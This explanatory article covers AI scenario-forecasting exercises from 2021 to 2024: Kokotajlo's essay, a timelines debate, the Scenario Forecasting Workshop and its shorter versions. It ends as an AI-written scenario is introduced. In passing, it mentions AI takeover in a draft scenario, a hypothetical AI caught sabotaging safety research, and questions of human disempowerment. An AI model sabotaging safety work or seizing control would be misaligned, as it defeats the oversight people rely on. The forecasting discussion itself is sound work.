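# The Scenario Forecasting Workshop: how Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had people write out AI futures

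## Where the exercise came from: vignettes in 2021 and a staged scenario in 2023

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Charlie Griffin organised the Scenario Forecasting Workshop in early 2024. Each participant described, in five dated steps, how they expected artificial intelligence to develop from then until it far surpassed human ability. Participants then met in groups of three, read each other's accounts, and estimated how their own forecasts would change if events followed an account up to a given step. Lifland and Griffin published the materials and their lessons as *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) on LessWrong, an online forum.

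Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues presented the exercise as a successor to an essay from 2021 and a written debate from 2023. Kokotajlo wrote the essay while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and took part in the debate while working at the AI company OpenAI. He later founded the AI Futures Project and became lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that he, Lifland and others published in April 2025.

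A scenario, which some people call a vignette, is a concrete, dated account of how events could unfold, here from the present to very advanced AI. Each numbered stage of a scenario describes the state of the world at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed meaning. For a version of the workshop in late 2024, the organisers defined it as AI that is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and also faster and cheaper. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI significantly better than the best humans at every such task.

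A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone's timeline median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. A conditional forecast is one made assuming something else has happened, such as "If the first three stages of this scenario came true, I would put AGI by 2027 at 50%." The workshop relied on forecasts of this kind.

### Future histories, one year at a time

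An early form of the exercise was the *Vignettes workshop*, which the research group AI Impacts held online on 25 and 26 June 2021. Participants wrote plausible future histories of the world, focusing mainly on AI, and then criticised the implausible parts of each other's work. The organisers' example of a useful criticism was to ask whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point. Participants needed no literary skill. They didn't need realistic views about the future either, since the aim was to write down the views they had and improve them. People could also criticise without writing a history themselves.

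Kokotajlo wrote an essay for this workshop, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo 2021), and posted it on 6 August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and repeated the process. One reason he gave for working this way was that trying to write a concrete example can teach the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Serious discussion of AI was mostly about abstractions, such as whether progress would be fast or slow, and he thought concrete stories were a neglected complement. He also objected that authors usually choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. The organisers of the later exercise repeated this last point almost word for word in the template *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, where they told participants that the goal was not to entertain anyone or prove a point,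 and asked for a "genuine best guess".

The essay covers 2022 to 2026. Chatbots become popular but remain shallow. Excitement builds through 2023, then fades in 2024 when the more ambitious products fail to appear. In 2025 developers gain more from letting models run longer before they answer than from making them bigger. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. Kokotajlo found the essay hard to write. He had to invent a lot to reach the level of detail he wanted, and he kept several steps that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better.

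Kokotajlo's predictions still held up well. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him year by year, and both thought that reality had stayed closer to the story than they would have expected. But Kokotajlo was wrong that new chip factories would ease the shortage by 2024, and that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological territories. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, added that Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, when both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo told Collier that some of his predictions had too few numbers for anyone to judge how right they were. He also said that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he regards scenarios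 as a complement to ordinary forecasting.

In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo explained why it stops where it does. His median for AGI when he wrote it was around 2029, and in his unfinished draft of 2027 AI systems take over. He found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he put the rest online first. He regretted that stopping there let readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away accept the story as about right, without noticing that its events, if they happened, would be strong evidence that something drastic was close. The 2023 debate addressed this problem by asking people for a number after each step of a scenario.

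### Four years, thirteen years, forty years

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, invited three people with very different expectations of when AI would transform the world to a three-hour written debate. They were Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Habryka's starting question, in *AI Timelines*, was when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. A job counted if AI could do it, even if an employer still had a person doing it. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

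Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from similar models, which estimate how much compute (calculation) it takes to train a transformative AI system and when developers will have that much. These models treat better algorithms as reducing the compute needed. They disagreed about how far AI still had to go. Cotra pointed out that the AI models of 2023 were poor at learning new things from a few examples and still behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She also thought that turning an impressive model into something useful takes a lot of tedious work, which the participants called "schlep". Kokotajlo granted that he had underestimated the schlep, but thought that it would add a few years and that AI could soon do much of it.

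Cotra put the chance that AI could replace nearly all remote workers within three or four years at about 25%, roughly half of Kokotajlo's figure. She said a gap like this is hard to argue about because it amounts to one bit of evidence that one person sees and the other doesn't, and that bit could be anywhere.

Erdil doubted the compute-based models themselves, though he could not name what they might be missing and did not think he needed to. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years on, he would judge a leading one to have captured all or most of what mattered. In that case he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

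They also disagreed about how to correct for optimism. Cotra and Erdil felt that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law describes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take. In his view, it applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to those made by extending a trend line. He said he had already made the correction, since he could easily picture AGI in 2025 and had doubled the wait to get 2027. The staged scenario he was about to propose is a series of imagined steps, so by his own reasoning its dates would tend to be too early.

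The group tried two ways of making the disagreement concrete. Erdil described his median world in general terms. Training runs keep growing for 5 to 10 years and then hit supply limits. AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and an AI company might earn $30 billion a year in ten. The AI industry is valuable in the way the technology industry already was, but it doesn't transform the economy. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should then take another thirty years rather than three or three hundred. Erdil answered that his median expressed the betting odds he would accept on intuition. He put a one-third chance on more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance on more than 175.

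They made more progress on a question about transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned in one setting to a very different one. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards timelines more like Cotra's if, in 2025, he saw an AI system trained on platform games and visual novels pick up its first shooting game after about an hour of play. The staged scenario was an attempt to collect more observations like this.

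### Six stages and three sets of credences

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario quickly, as a prompt for discussion. Its stages, in brief:

1. Early 2024: a company releases a bigger and better model than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. It can read a screenshot and produce keystrokes and mouse clicks.
2. Third quarter of 2024: the company trains this model to act as a general assistant. Users can leave it running in the background while it writes and debugs code or checks documents, and the public excitement resembles that over ChatGPT.
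3. Early 2025: a still bigger model appears, with better software around it. It plays board games and some video games decently on the first try.
4. Third quarter of 2025: a newer model learns continually from its customers' tasks, and its progress does not level off. Millions of people treat it as a coworker and give it their passwords. Some claim that researchers at the leading AI companies have roughly doubled their productivity.
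5. Early 2026: the next version refuses to help the public with machine-learning research. Leaks indicate that inside the company it does basically all of that work, while the humans watch the results and make suggestions.
6. Third quarter of 2026: superintelligent AGI exists, by any definition the reader likes.

He then asked what each person's credence in "AGI by 2027" would be at every stage, with stage 0 as the present. He later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median prediction was about a year slower.

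| After stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra explained that her numbers rise so evenly because the whole story seemed plausible to her, but she thought each stage might take more scale or more schlep than Kokotajlo had allowed.

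The percentages are easier to compare as odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The factor by which a person's odds grow measures how strongly they take an event to point towards AGI by 2027, whatever credence they began with. Take the step from stage 4 to stage 5:

- Erdil goes from 30% to 95%. His odds rise from 30/70, or about 0.43, to 95/5, or 19. That is a factor of about 44.
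- Kokotajlo goes from 90% to 95%, so his odds rise from 9 to 19, a factor of about 2.1.
- Cotra goes from 75% to 87%, so her odds rise from 3 to about 6.7, a factor of about 2.2.

Between stage 0 and stage 4 the three are much closer together. Kokotajlo's odds grow 9-fold over that stretch, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's nearly 7-fold. Erdil therefore reads the early evidence in about the same way as the others, only from a far lower starting point, and a single event then brings him level with Kokotajlo. For him the question is whether AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo thinks the matter is nearly settled before that happens. (The figure of 44 is sensitive to rounding, since small changes near 100% move the odds a lot. Had Erdil answered 90% at stage 5, the factor would be 21, still ten times the others'.)

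The jump surprised another participant, who would have expected someone with Erdil's views to think AGI could still be a decade off if AI was merely doing a lot of research. Erdil explained that he had taken the words "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that AI was doing nearly all the work of running an AI company, and he found it hard to imagine a world where that was true and AGI did not exist. If AI could do the research but not take over the company's other tasks, his probability would be far below 95%, and he might raise it only slightly between stages 4 and 5, or not at all.

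The factor of 44 could shrink to about 1 depending on how one reads a sentence, but they had still found a real disagreement through the table. Cotra expected the narrower case. She thought developers would train systems specifically for coding and AI research, and that these could speed up that research enormously while remaining worse than people at learning unfamiliar things. Erdil did not expect that combination. They had touched on this several times in three hours of general argument, but how much of his forecast depended on it became clear only from the 95%.

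Other stages were vague too. Before Cotra and Erdil gave their numbers, Habryka warned that the early stages would be hard to put probabilities on, and another participant agreed. At stage 3, for example, one person asked whether the model had trained on very similar games, because then its success would be little evidence of transfer; another had assumed that it had. Erdil thought the stages were too vague for anyone to decide in practice whether they had happened. The same worry came up in 2026, when he and Kokotajlo discussed which stage the world had reached. Kokotajlo agreed that the stages were vague but thought the exercise was still worthwhile, and he asked for suggestions to make the scenario more precise.

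### Proposals for a better version

The dialogue ends with a proposal to repeat the exercise in what one participant called "a more parallelized and symmetric version". Several people would each write a concrete sequence of events, and the others would forecast how they would update on each event. In 2023 the participants had done this only for Kokotajlo's future. Erdil's slow world had no stages, so nobody had to state how far ten uneventful years would lower their credence in early AGI. A scenario that ends in superintelligence in 2026 can only show what would persuade a sceptic, so the participants would also need one in which AGI fails to arrive to find out what would persuade Kokotajlo that he was wrong.

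Kokotajlo sketched a better version of the experiment in the comments. A reader who liked the idea described it as an expanded exercise with several average worlds instead of one. Habryka wrote in his introduction that he and Kokotajlo were keen to flesh out more concrete scenarios and collect more data on how people would update on them. The workshop in early 2024 did both, with every participant writing a scenario and others giving conditional forecasts on it.

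In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the dialogue for LessWrong. He thought most of its arguments were still relevant, but suggested that its most important effect was plausibly giving Kokotajlo a prototype of this method. By then, as he understood it, Kokotajlo and others had run similar exercises several times and participants had found them valuable, though he was not sure how many had changed their minds.

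## The workshop of early 2024: format, scenarios and feedback

Lifland and Griffin published their account of the workshop on 8 March 2024. Kokotajlo did not co-write it, but he and Lifland were working together around that time through the Astra fellowship, which Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, had scheduled for 8 January to 1 April 2024. In a testimonial for Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote that they first worked with Kokotajlo there, and that a scenario they began during the programme eventually became *AI 2027*. Lifland wrote most of its first draft, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit", as he told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

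*Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette* lists Kokotajlo among the leaders of a shorter, late-2024 version of the workshop. Lifland and Griffin did not mention him as a leader of the original.

### Four reasons to write a scenario

Lifland and Griffin thought that writing a scenario could clarify the writer's views. People may find that something they believe in the abstract is hard to turn into events, or that two of their beliefs conflict. This happened to the team behind *AI 2027* when they planned an ending in which people slow AI development down and things go well. They wanted the ending to work even if making the AI systems safe took more than two or three months. Lifland told Filan that they tried for a while but could not write a realistic version, because it needed geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. In the published ending, a few months are enough, and Lifland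 agreed that humanity gets luckier in it than it should expect. The team's failure to write the longer version is weak evidence that a longer slowdown would be hard to arrange, since they may have missed a way to do it.

Writing can also raise questions the writer had not considered, or show that a small question matters more than it seemed. The same team had to decide what goals the AI systems in their story would have, and realised that they didn't know. They wrote out several hypotheses, which became a separate forecast published with the scenario. They used the most likely one in the story, though Lifland recalled giving it only perhaps 10% or 20%.

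A scenario also helps other people understand what the writer means by a term such as "AGI" or "slow takeoff", a gradual rise from human-level to far superhuman AI. Kasten wrote a scenario to explore how AGI might happen if it happens soon, with AGI arriving in 2027 but ASI only in about 2037. One reader replied that they couldn't see what would hold progress up for ten years. That disagreement wouldn't have come up if the scenario had stopped at AGI. Lifland also told Filan that a scenario feels more pressing or real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. That helps a writer get attention, but it doesn't mean the scenario is likely.

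The last reason was to put a forecast on record, so that people could compare it with what happened. Lifland and Griffin acknowledged that scenarios have both advantages and disadvantages for this compared with questions that have clear answers, and suggested that writers include some of those questions too. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had shown the need for them, since he later found that some of its predictions had too few numbers to judge. In *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors similarly complained that claims about the future are often vague, and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

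### Session 1: writing five stages

Each participant began by writing a scenario in five stages, from the present to ASI. In 2023 there had been only one scenario, in which AI progressed quickly. This time participants chose their own pace, so someone who expected ASI in 2060 could use the first stage or two to cover a decade of slow progress.

Lifland explained to Filan why a scenario goes wrong if the writer keeps adding whatever is most likely to happen next. Suppose that in any month there is a 3% chance of some very strange event. A writer who considers each month separately will always leave it out. But the chance of at least one such event is about 31% over a year and 84% over five years, so the finished story is much calmer than the future the writer actually expects.

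The obvious remedy is to add a few surprises, and Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably should have had more. But he thought critics could easily attack any particular surprise because it would be very unlikely.

### Session 2: reading and forecasting in groups of three

Participants then formed groups of three to review, discuss and revise their scenarios. To guide the discussion, they considered what their median date for ASI would be if they saw each other's scenarios come true up to a given stage.

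Here is an invented example. Asha has written a scenario, and Ben and Chloe give their medians for it.

| What they have seen | Ben's median for ASI | Chloe's median for ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2040 | 2040 |
| Stage 2, in 2026: AI writes nearly all the code at the leading AI companies | 2040 | 2031 |
| Stage 3, in 2027: AI carries out whole AI research projects without people | 2030 | 2029 |

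If Ben and Chloe had only compared their medians at the start, they would have thought they agreed. They also nearly agree about what happens once AI is doing research. But Chloe expects AI to be doing the research soon after it can write the code, and Ben doesn't. They now know to discuss what a researcher does besides writing code, and whether AI could learn it quickly.

The organisers included matching questions about the probability of human disempowerment, meaning that people lose control over their future, and the probability of a good future. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because a small group could use AI to seize power, which would leave humans in charge but produce a future few people would call good. People who agree about dates can also disagree on these questions. Suppose that in stage 4 of Asha's scenario a company catches its AI sabotaging safety research and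 carries on anyway. Ben might raise his probability of disempowerment from 20% to 60%, while Chloe leaves hers at 20% because she expects the government to step in.

In 2023 Kokotajlo had asked for the probability of AGI by a fixed year, 2027. A median works better when every scenario runs at a different speed, but it is harder to interpret because it can get later just through the passing of time. For example, someone who thinks ASI is equally likely to arrive in any year, if it hasn't already, might in 2024 have a median of 2034, ten years away. If 2027 comes and they have learned only that ASI hasn't arrived, their median is still ten years away, in 2037. If they instead answer "2034" for a stage that takes place in 2027, the events of that stage have brought their forecast forward by three years, even though the date hasn't changed.

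McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a more formal method in *Conditional Trees* to look for events that would change people's minds. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with very good forecasting records). From the interviews they produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. They also estimated each question's "value of information" for a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This value depends on how far an answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is.

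The workshop's question gives only the size of the change. If participants also estimate how likely a stage is, they can check whether their numbers fit together. Imagine someone who puts ASI by 2035 at 30%, and would raise that to 60% if they saw a certain stage come true. They think the stage has a 40% chance of happening. The 30% has to be an average over the futures with and without the stage:

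0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × (probability without the stage) = 30%

The probability without the stage must therefore be 10%. If the person would instead say 25%, at least one of their other numbers is wrong. The calculation works only with probabilities by a fixed date, because medians don't average this way.

### Session 3 and the published scenarios

In the third session the groups carried on discussing and revising without set questions, and the workshop ended with a short session for feedback.

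Six participants agreed to share their scenarios, three under their own names and three anonymously, and the organisers put these in a public folder. The number of responses to the feedback survey suggests that at least 17 other people took part, but their scenarios are not in the folder. Some participants and organisers worked in the AI industry. Lifland and Griffin wrote in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* that nobody had used proprietary information and that each scenario represented only its author's views.

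One of the three named writers was Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the 2023 debate. She wrote in rough hardware notes added to her scenario that Meta and Microsoft had each ordered 150,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and that there was a big backlog for Nvidia's H100 GPU. The order figure resembles an estimate in PC Gamer's *Meta's insatiable appetite for Nvidia AI chips* that Meta bought 150,000 H100s in 2023, a volume only Microsoft rivalled. Cotra also cited someone else's rough calculations that 50,000 H100s running at half their full speed could train a model the size of Google's Gemini in about a month.

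Figures like these matter to the timing of a scenario because the number of chips on order limits how soon a much bigger model can appear.

A commenter on the post checked the claim about Gemini. They took an H100 to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a month to be 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds:

50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations

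They then compared this with Epoch's estimates of the compute Google had used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest version, and found it close enough. Lifland replied that Epoch's estimate had been 9 × 10²⁵ when the calculations behind Cotra's note were made, but that its notebook now gave 7.7 × 10²⁵ and its website 5 × 10²⁵. He said he would ask about the difference. Epoch later listed the model at 5 × 10²⁵ and labelled the figure low-precision.

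The choice of estimate makes only a modest difference to the claim:

| Estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Time on 50,000 H100s at 50% of full speed |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 23 days |
| 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations | 36 days |
| 9 × 10²⁵ operations | 42 days |

"Around a month" is a fair description of all three. The highest estimate for Gemini is also only 1.8 times the lowest, a smaller spread than one might expect from how Epoch AI made the estimates. Its researchers combined the known details of Google's hardware with an estimate from the model's benchmark scores. For the benchmark estimate, they fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose training compute they knew, then read off the compute that would match Gemini's results. When they tried this on models with known compute, they were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

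The commenter's other question could change the answer more. The commenter had assumed that companies train with 16-bit numbers, and asked how sure anyone was that companies didn't use 8-bit ones, which are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Nvidia's specification for the H100 with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice the speed that the commenter used. At 50% of the 8-bit speed, the same training would take between 12 and 21 days.

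Cotra's figures also give an idea of what could come next. On the commenter's assumptions, 150,000 H100s could perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's later model Grok-3 took that many operations to train, about nine times its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This is an upper limit for either Meta or Microsoft, because the company would have had to connect all the chips it had ordered and use them for nothing else.

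The commenter could check Cotra's claim because she had given a number of chips, a length of time and a rate of use, rather than writing only that companies would soon be able to train much bigger models. But the arithmetic doesn't show how capable a model with nine times the compute would be.

### What participants thought of it

Twenty-three people filled out the feedback survey, and nearly all said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion.

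The preference for writing is a little surprising, because the conditional questions were part of the discussion, and in 2023 they had uncovered a disagreement that hours of argument had not. One possible reason is the amount of work. Each person had two other scenarios to read, each with five stages, and answering all three questions about every stage would have meant making 30 forecasts. The debaters in 2023 made seven each, including the one for the present. Another possible reason is that Habryka had brought together people who disagreed widely, and a group of three with similar views would have had less to argue about.

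Lifland and Griffin put their ideas for improvements into instructions for anyone who wanted to run the workshop again. In *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* itself, they mainly suggested spending much more of the time on writing and less on discussion, which they thought might be more valuable. The late 2024 version followed this advice and set aside 75 of its 90 minutes for writing.

Lifland himself thought the workshop was mostly valuable as a "forcing function" that made people do what they had already wanted to do. He thought it was good for people to spend more time writing scenarios, especially if they enjoyed it, and he encouraged others to experiment with the format. He called the workshop an initial pilot and suspected that some similar exercise would be substantially more valuable.

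If Lifland is right, the high approval in the survey is not very surprising, because people who already wanted to write a scenario were likely to be pleased when they got the time and company to do it. An organiser can't tell from the answers whether people with less interest in the subject would feel the same. There was also no comparison group, such as people who spent the same hours writing alone or reading about AI, so an organiser can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of setting aside time to think. The preference for writing is more useful to an organiser, because the same people had tried both parts.

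The survey also did not measure accuracy. People can enjoy an exercise and feel that it has clarified their thinking without forecasting any better afterwards. If the organisers had asked everyone for their ASI median before the first session and again after the last, they would have learned how many people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. Judging the forecasts requires comparing the scenarios with later events, and outsiders can do this only for the six that their writers chose to share.

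## Shorter versions in 2024 and the scenarios they produced

In 2024 Nikola Jurkovic and Romeo Dean ran a version of the workshop for the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard. Participants made some forecasts that they could check within a year. According to Jurkovic's comment on *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, they read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and talking in small groups.

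### Seven benchmarks for January 2025

Jurkovic and Dean dropped the part where people estimated how likely ASI and doom would be by the end of each other's scenarios. Jurkovic thought this improved the session, but didn't explain why. One weakness of these estimates is that they can rarely be checked against what happens. Someone might say that a colleague's scenario would raise their probability of doom to 60%, but if the scenario doesn't come true, nobody learns whether 60% was reasonable.

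The two organisers also added forecasts of how well AI would do on seven benchmarks, or standard tests, by 31 January 2025. Participants made these forecasts through private questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The benchmarks were:

- GPQA: very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry
- SWE-bench: real problems from software projects, which the AI has to fix by changing the code
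- GAIA: questions for a general assistant that take several steps, such as searching the web and reading a file
- InterCode (Bash): tasks that the AI carries out by typing commands
- WebArena: tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums
- METR tasks: how many tasks AI can complete from a set made by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own
- LMSys arena: a rating based on which of two anonymous answers people prefer, relative to a version of GPT-4 from November 2023

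The arena uses Elo ratings, as chess does. If a model is 100 points ahead of the older GPT-4, people should prefer its answers about 64% of the time.

Numbers like these make a story more precise. Two participants might both write that AI agents will be much better at using computers by the end of 2024, even though one expects AI to solve 25% of SWE-bench and the other expects 70%.

The students' forecasts were private, but AISST also published a series of questions on Metaculus, *AI Benchmarks* (2024), and its members said Lifland's work had inspired the series. Dean wrote *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), and there were similar questions on SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena. The deadline was a month earlier than the workshop's, so the results give a good idea of what the students were trying to predict.

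| Benchmark | Best score in early 2024 | Best score before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60% | 87.7% |
| SWE-bench, unassisted | 14% | 29.4% |
| GAIA | 24% | 65.1% |
| WebArena | 14% | 57.1% |

"Much better" would fairly describe every row, even though the best score roughly quadrupled on WebArena and doubled on SWE-bench, where AI still failed on about seven in ten problems. The participant who had 70% in mind would have been badly wrong, but nobody could have known that from the sentence in the scenario.

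The timing of a forecast also matters. The forecasters' final answer to the public GPQA question was 87.6%, almost exactly right, but the question stayed open until 31 December, so they could change their answers as new results came out. Workshop participants have to commit to their forecasts months ahead.

A group from AISST did this in February 2025, when ten people forecast the best score by the end of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test that OpenAI had introduced in August 2024. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), their combined median was 94.2%, and they gave about a three-in-four chance that the score would be above 90.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which was 13.3 percentage points below the group's median.

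A benchmark score still leaves out much of what people want to know from a scenario, such as whether anyone can use the AI's work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. They also approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the share of AI changes they would accept was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average.

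A participant who forecasts 90% on SWE-bench therefore can't assume that AI will do 90% of a programmer's work. If their scenario has companies replacing their programmers that year, they need to explain how AI went from scoring well on the benchmark to doing the whole job. The difference between the benchmark and the job may also explain a scenario in which little changes.

Jurkovic later thought that seven benchmarks had been too many for the time available. He would have kept about three (GPQA, SWE-bench and the arena rating) or given participants much longer. To forecast a benchmark well, a person needs to know what it tests, what the best score is and how fast that score has been rising. Learning this for seven benchmarks leaves less time for writing the scenario. The three he preferred cover scientific knowledge, programming and what ordinary users like. But dropping GAIA and WebArena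 would leave little information about whether AI can do everyday tasks on a computer, which matters in any scenario where people hand their work over to it.

### Ninety minutes at The Curve

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, led a 90-minute session on writing scenarios at The Curve, a conference about AI in Berkeley, California, on 22–24 November 2024. In *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, the organisers said they would invite researchers from AI companies, policy analysts, journalists and investors, including people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted faster progress. About the 2024 conference, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) reports that 220 people attended.

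They replaced the five stages of the original workshop with two. In the template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, they gave participants 35 minutes to write about the run-up to the first AGI and 40 minutes for what came after it. They advised anyone running the session again to allow more time if possible.

They also suggested definitions of AGI and ASI, which was sensible with such a mixed group. Their standard for AGI is demanding because it includes the work of the best AI researchers. As a rough guide for ASI, they suggested AI that is as far ahead of the best humans as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

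For the run-up to AGI, participants could consider:

- when someone will create AGI, who it will be, and how far behind the others will be
- how the developers will train it and what they will do to make it safe
- who will find out soon afterwards, and how they will react
- whether anyone will steal the model or the secrets behind it
- what goals it will have, if it makes sense to speak of goals

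For the period afterwards, the questions were:

- whether AGI will automate AI research, and how much faster the research will go
- whether it will lead to ASI, why or why not, and how long that will take
- how those who control AGI will use it, and when the public will get access
- what will happen between countries, and whether they will coordinate
- what goals later systems will have
- how the story ends for people on Earth, and what happens to the resources of space

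Participants who tried to answer everything had about five minutes for each of the template's 14 main questions. The organisers asked for as much detail as people could manage, though they admitted that any forecast this specific would be inaccurate. They wanted each participant's best guess, as accurate as that level of detail allowed.

The two-stage version is easier to explain and finish in one sitting, but it gives other people fewer places to make a forecast. In the original workshop, a participant who expected AGI in 2045 could have divided the twenty years before it into three stages, and a reader could have said how each stage would change their own timeline. The new template puts all twenty years into the first stage. If the reader waits until the end of that stage to make a forecast, AGI already exists in the scenario, so they can no longer forecast when it will arrive.

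But the new version assumes less about what happens after AGI. Everyone in the original wrote a path to ASI, whereas participants at The Curve could say that AGI would not lead to ASI, or not for a long time.

In a comment on the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo wrote that people had told him the discussion was less valuable than being forced to write out their median scenario, which matches the feedback from the first workshop. He and the other organisers therefore concentrated mostly on the writing in later runs. But the conditional forecasts had been part of the discussion, and the writing at The Curve left only 15 minutes for everything else. That was too little time to read someone else's scenario closely, let alone make forecasts about it. The organisers did arrange for scenarios to go into a shared folder, unless the writer objected, and offered to print them for others to look at.

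### Dave Kasten: AGI in 2027, ASI in 2037

In the scenario Kasten wrote at The Curve and then posted online, Anthropic creates AGI in early to mid-2027 and calls it Shannon. OpenAI is about three months behind, Meta six months, and Google nine to twelve.

The companies all get there in similar ways. For a few months, making models bigger seems to stop working. The companies copy o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons for longer before it answers, and improve the software around their models. In 2025 and 2026 they use early automated AI researchers to test many versions of that software at once. They also buy new training data and generate more of their own.

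If every company has the same ideas, something else has to decide which one wins, and Kasten chose company culture. In his scenario, Anthropic's staff feel safer speaking up, so they make slightly better and faster decisions about whether to go ahead with a model. Kasten, a former McKinsey consultant, said his background had influenced this choice. He also said that in many possible worlds OpenAI, Google, Meta or a small startup would have come first. Readers can't tell from the story whether he gave Anthropic a 30% chance or an 80% one, because a writer asked to name the first company has to pick one either way.

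The account stays detailed for a while after AGI arrives. Anthropic runs Shannon in a protected environment and at first lets its work leave only on paper. The company uses Shannon mostly for research, including on ways to detect a dangerous AGI elsewhere, and begins sharing its safety methods with competitors because its lead is so short. China steals enough from several companies to build its own AGI.

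ASI then takes until about 2037 because it needs an enormous increase in computing power, not because a treaty or government holds it back. Kasten says that life between 2027 and 2037 is too strange to predict, and ends the scenario there.

Readers mostly objected to this gap. One couldn't see what would hold progress up, since the companies would have a very profitable AGI, plenty of hardware, and governments that wanted to race. Another also expected a shorter gap but guessed it would still take about five years, because making better chips is physical work that AGI can't fully speed up until it is good at robotics. A third thought that an AI with expert knowledge of thousands of subjects would already be ASI for all practical purposes. This objection depends partly on the definition of ASI, since the template also requires the AI to be far better than the best specialist in each subject.

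Kasten replied that the gap might well be the most mistaken part of the piece. He had added it as he was running out of time, and wanted to provoke debate. He explained the intuition behind it by imagining a world with many more countries, only a few of which had nuclear weapons. Those few would use so much of their nuclear material to destroy other countries' weapons programmes that they would take a long time to save enough for Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. For AI, this seems to mean that the owners of the first AGIs would be too busy holding back rivals to build ASI quickly.

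That explanation differs from the one in the scenario, where the delay comes from the amount of computing power needed. Both could be true, but the first suggests watching for AI developers attacking or blocking each other, while the second suggests watching how much more computing power each improvement takes. Kasten might have noticed this difference during the session if someone had questioned him about it for ten minutes.

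His reply also makes it hard to treat 2037, his date for AGI, as a forecast. In the scenario he called it the default timeline he was predicting, as the template required, but elsewhere in the post he described the piece as exploring how AGI might happen if it happens soon. A probability beside the date, or the word "guess", would have helped readers. Kasten considered changing the date to "203X" before posting, but kept it because it was what he had written in the workshop. This also let readers see the weak point and ask him to work out the argument properly.

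### Claude: a stable world by 2030

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, wrote another entry. Someone who had not been at the session later posted it as *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)’s AGI scenario* and guessed, with 65% confidence, that the template was Claude's only prompt.

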